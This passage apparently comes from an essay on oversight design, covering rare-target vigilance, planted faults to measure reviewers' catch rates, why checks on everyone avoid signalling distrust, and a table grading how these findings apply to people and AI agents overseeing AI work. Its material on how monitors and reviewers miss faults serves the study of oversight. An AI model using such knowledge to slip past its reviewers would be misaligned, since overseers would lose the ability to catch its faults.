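In later experiments, Wolfe and other colleagues found that making targets rare changed how willing people were to report one, while their ability to tell targets from other objects stayed about the same. Several attempts to correct this failed. Short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback did help, and people kept up their performance when targets became rare again. The result also implies that someone who is more willing to report a fault will raise more false alarms.

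For code review, suppose the engineer reads 40 changes a week and 1% contain a serious fault, so she sees a real fault about once every two and a half weeks. If the company adds two changes with planted faults each week, about 6% of the changes she reads are faulty, and her reading load rises by only 5%. After 50 weeks she has seen 100 planted faults. If she caught 50 of them, her true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. Her catch rate can't be estimated from the 20 or so real faults she saw, because nobody knows how many she missed.

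Planted faults test reviewers only on the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted faults, and the company must make sure that none reaches its products. But unlike surveys, this method doesn't rely on people to judge their own vigilance.

### Why a check on everyone accuses nobody

People take a check as an accusation when it tells them something about what the checker thinks. Suppose a team leader suspects 5% of her colleagues of careless handling of passwords. She asks for the logs of 80% of the people she suspects and 10% of the others. Let π be the share she suspects, and let *s* and *t* be the chances that she checks someone she does and does not suspect. For a colleague who receives her request, the chance that she suspects him is

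πs / (πs + (1 − π)t)

With these numbers, the chance rises from 5% to about 30%, so he has reason to feel accused. If she asks everyone for their logs, *s* and *t* are both 1 and the chance stays at 5%, so he learns nothing about her opinion of him from the request. Choosing people by lottery works equally well, as long as everyone can see that the lottery is fair.

Financial audits already work this way. The law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, so a finance director has no reason to take an audit as an insult.

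Exemptions can make checks seem like an accusation again. If a developer lets its most trusted engineers skip the second reader, the others learn that they are trusted less. Checking one person more thoroughly can also reveal distrust, since a colleague who gets six questions when everyone else gets one will wonder why. And a rule can still express distrust of a whole group, as many givers felt in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment. A developer could reduce that risk by applying the rule to managers too and introducing it before anything goes wrong.

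### How far the findings apply to AI

The table grades how well findings from other settings carry over to the four relationships in AI. "Supported" means evidence from AI itself agrees with the finding. "Plausible" means the same causes should operate in AI, but nobody has properly tested whether they do. "Unsupported" means a difference between the settings removes the cause, or there is no good reason to expect the same result.

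| Relationship in AI | Finding from elsewhere | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues at a developer | People who know of a breach leave it to someone else | Plausible | Engineers are peers, as doctors are, but many have no professional duty to report |
| Colleagues at a developer | A check on everyone avoids giving offence | Plausible | The reasoning doesn't depend on the kind of work, but no experiment has compared required and requested reviews at a developer |
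| Staff and users with agents | A good record raises trust and lowers attention | Supported | Some users say so themselves, though more of them mention the stakes |
| Staff and users with agents | Friendship makes the checker lenient | Unsupported | An agent has no career to protect and no friendship to lose |
| Staff and users with agents | Planted faults reveal how much people miss | Supported | Anthropic's planted commands did this with paid testers |
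| Staff and users with agents | Planted faults keep people alert | Plausible | It works for images, but reading code takes longer and needs more judgement |
| Outside evaluators and developers | Social ties soften a published judgement | Plausible | Evaluators also know the people they judge and want to be invited back, but no study has compared their reports with what they missed |
| Outside evaluators and developers | A successor's review makes the checker stricter | Plausible | The evidence comes from one country and from audits with far more detailed standards |
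| The public and developers | Trust makes people check less | Unsupported | Most people have no means of checking a developer, whether they trust it or not |

Outside evaluators of AI differ from auditors mainly in lacking settled rules. An auditor who wants to please a client still has to count the stock. An AI evaluator has few procedures of that kind, limited choice over what to examine, and little legal liability if she misses something. Ties to the developer should therefore have more room to influence her than ties to a client have to influence an auditor, so it is risky to treat the effects found among auditors as an upper limit.

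Full rotation would be difficult for evaluators because so few people can do the work. If a team has four months at a developer and needs the first month to learn its systems, bringing in a new team each time would use up a quarter of every visit. The example of the departing partners in China suggests a less demanding arrangement, in which a developer could keep its evaluator and give a second organisation the right to re-examine part of her work, chosen at random after she finishes. She would then expect an informed reader to check her work, much as the auditors in Gujarat expected a backcheck.

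That arrangement is harder to copy with agents, because one agent may not work more carefully when another will review its work. A reviewing agent from a different developer should miss fewer of the same faults than a second copy of the same model would, although two models trained on similar data could still miss the same ones. Planted faults can test this too. If each model misses 20% of the planted faults and both miss the same ones, the second reviewer catches nothing extra. If only 4% of all the planted faults get past both models, their errors are roughly independent.
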